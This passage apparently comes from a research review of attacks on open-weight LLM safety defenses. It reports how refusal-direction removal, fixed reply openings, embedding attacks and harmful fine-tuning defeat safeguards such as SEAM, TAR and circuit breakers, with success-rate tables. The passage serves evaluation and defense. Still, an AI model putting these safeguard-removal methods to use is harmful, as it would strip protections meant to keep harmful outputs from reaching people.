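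In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav trained Llama 3.1 8B with each safeguard to refuse harmful requests, then attacked it without fine-tuning. They removed a refusal direction from the weights of one layer at a time, or wrote a fixed opening for the reply. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Requests and safeguard | No attack | Fixed opening | Direction removed |
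|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, none | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
| BeaverTails, none | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |

The last column counts a request as broken if any of 96 versions of the attack succeeded, which exaggerates what a single edit can do. But with only five versions, chosen using a separate set of requests, Kuo and colleagues succeeded against SEAM on 95 percent of AdvBench and 69 percent of BeaverTails. SEAM did about as badly on HarmBench. TAR's HarmBench result is unclear because the paper gives it as 33 percent in one table and 77 percent in another.

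Neither of these attacks optimizes vectors. But the refusal direction gives an attacker much less freedom than an unrestricted soft prompt, so SEAM is unlikely to stop a well-tuned embedding attack. The weak results for the fixed opening suggest, though, that these models can start to agree and still avoid a harmful answer, so an attack that optimizes only the opening might do worse than expected. Kuo and colleagues also propose training the model to resist removal of the refusal direction, which lowered the success of their attacks by 10 to 20 percent.

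TAR may be harder to break with embedding attacks. It resisted tampering best in the experiments by Che and colleagues, which included a limited embedding attack, but it also ruined the model's writing. The published TAR model in TamperBench also lost capability, scoring 18 percent on MMLU-Pro compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst StrongREJECT score by 0.12, but few developers would accept that loss of capability in exchange.

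Defenses against altered activations don't prevent fine-tuning either. The triplet-loss model by Simko and colleagues had a worst score of 0.87 in TamperBench, compared with 0.88 for the same Llama model without a defense. Models with circuit breakers or latent adversarial training refused about as rarely after malicious tampering as the undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defenses and attacked them. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a weaker attack with few training steps and mostly harmless data. A tuned version of Booster, which trains a model so that a harmful fine-tuning step achieves less, cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help against a careless or poorly equipped attacker, but the same model scored at least 0.82 under the strong attack.

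### Added risk and value as a test

For most open-weight models, embedding attacks add little to the risk of misuse. Attackers can already fine-tune the model or remove its refusal direction, and either method gives a more convenient result. The added risk is greater where a server accepts embedding vectors as input to a model with private weights. It would also grow if someone developed a safeguard that reliably stopped fine-tuning but not embedding attacks.

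Embedding attacks are useful as a test whether or not criminals would choose them. Fine-tuning measures how harmful a model can become after more training, and some of the harmful ability may come from the new data. An embedding attack tests the model as released. Answer forcing can distort the results, but optimizing a universal attack on some requests and testing it on others makes this less likely. The universal attack also quickly exposed the weakness of circuit breakers. With vectors optimized on other requests, Schwinn and colleagues succeeded on 97.5 percent of unseen requests to the defended Mistral model and 96.25 percent to the defended Llama 3.

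A developer who wants to know the worst that could happen after release also needs to test fine-tuning, with several random seeds and settings, rather than rely on published claims of resistance. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, while outside testers estimate that the best defenses withstand several hundred.

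Developers have published little evidence of such testing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that public disclosures did not suggest that developers of leading open-weight models had comprehensively tested them with the safeguards removed. It adds that Meta generally gives no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. Hossain and colleagues (2026) similarly complained that safety tests often cover only the original model and not the versions that users can make from it. Developers may do more testing in private, but outsiders can't assess it.

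*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested Qwen3.5-9B and two smaller models with special safeguards, using malicious system prompts with prefilled replies, and removal of refusal directions. Harmful replies increased substantially, and the paper calls for broader testing before release, covering prompts, internal representations and weights. The tests on representations could include embedding attacks. TamperBench already has one such attack, and a universal version would not require optimizing new vectors for every request.
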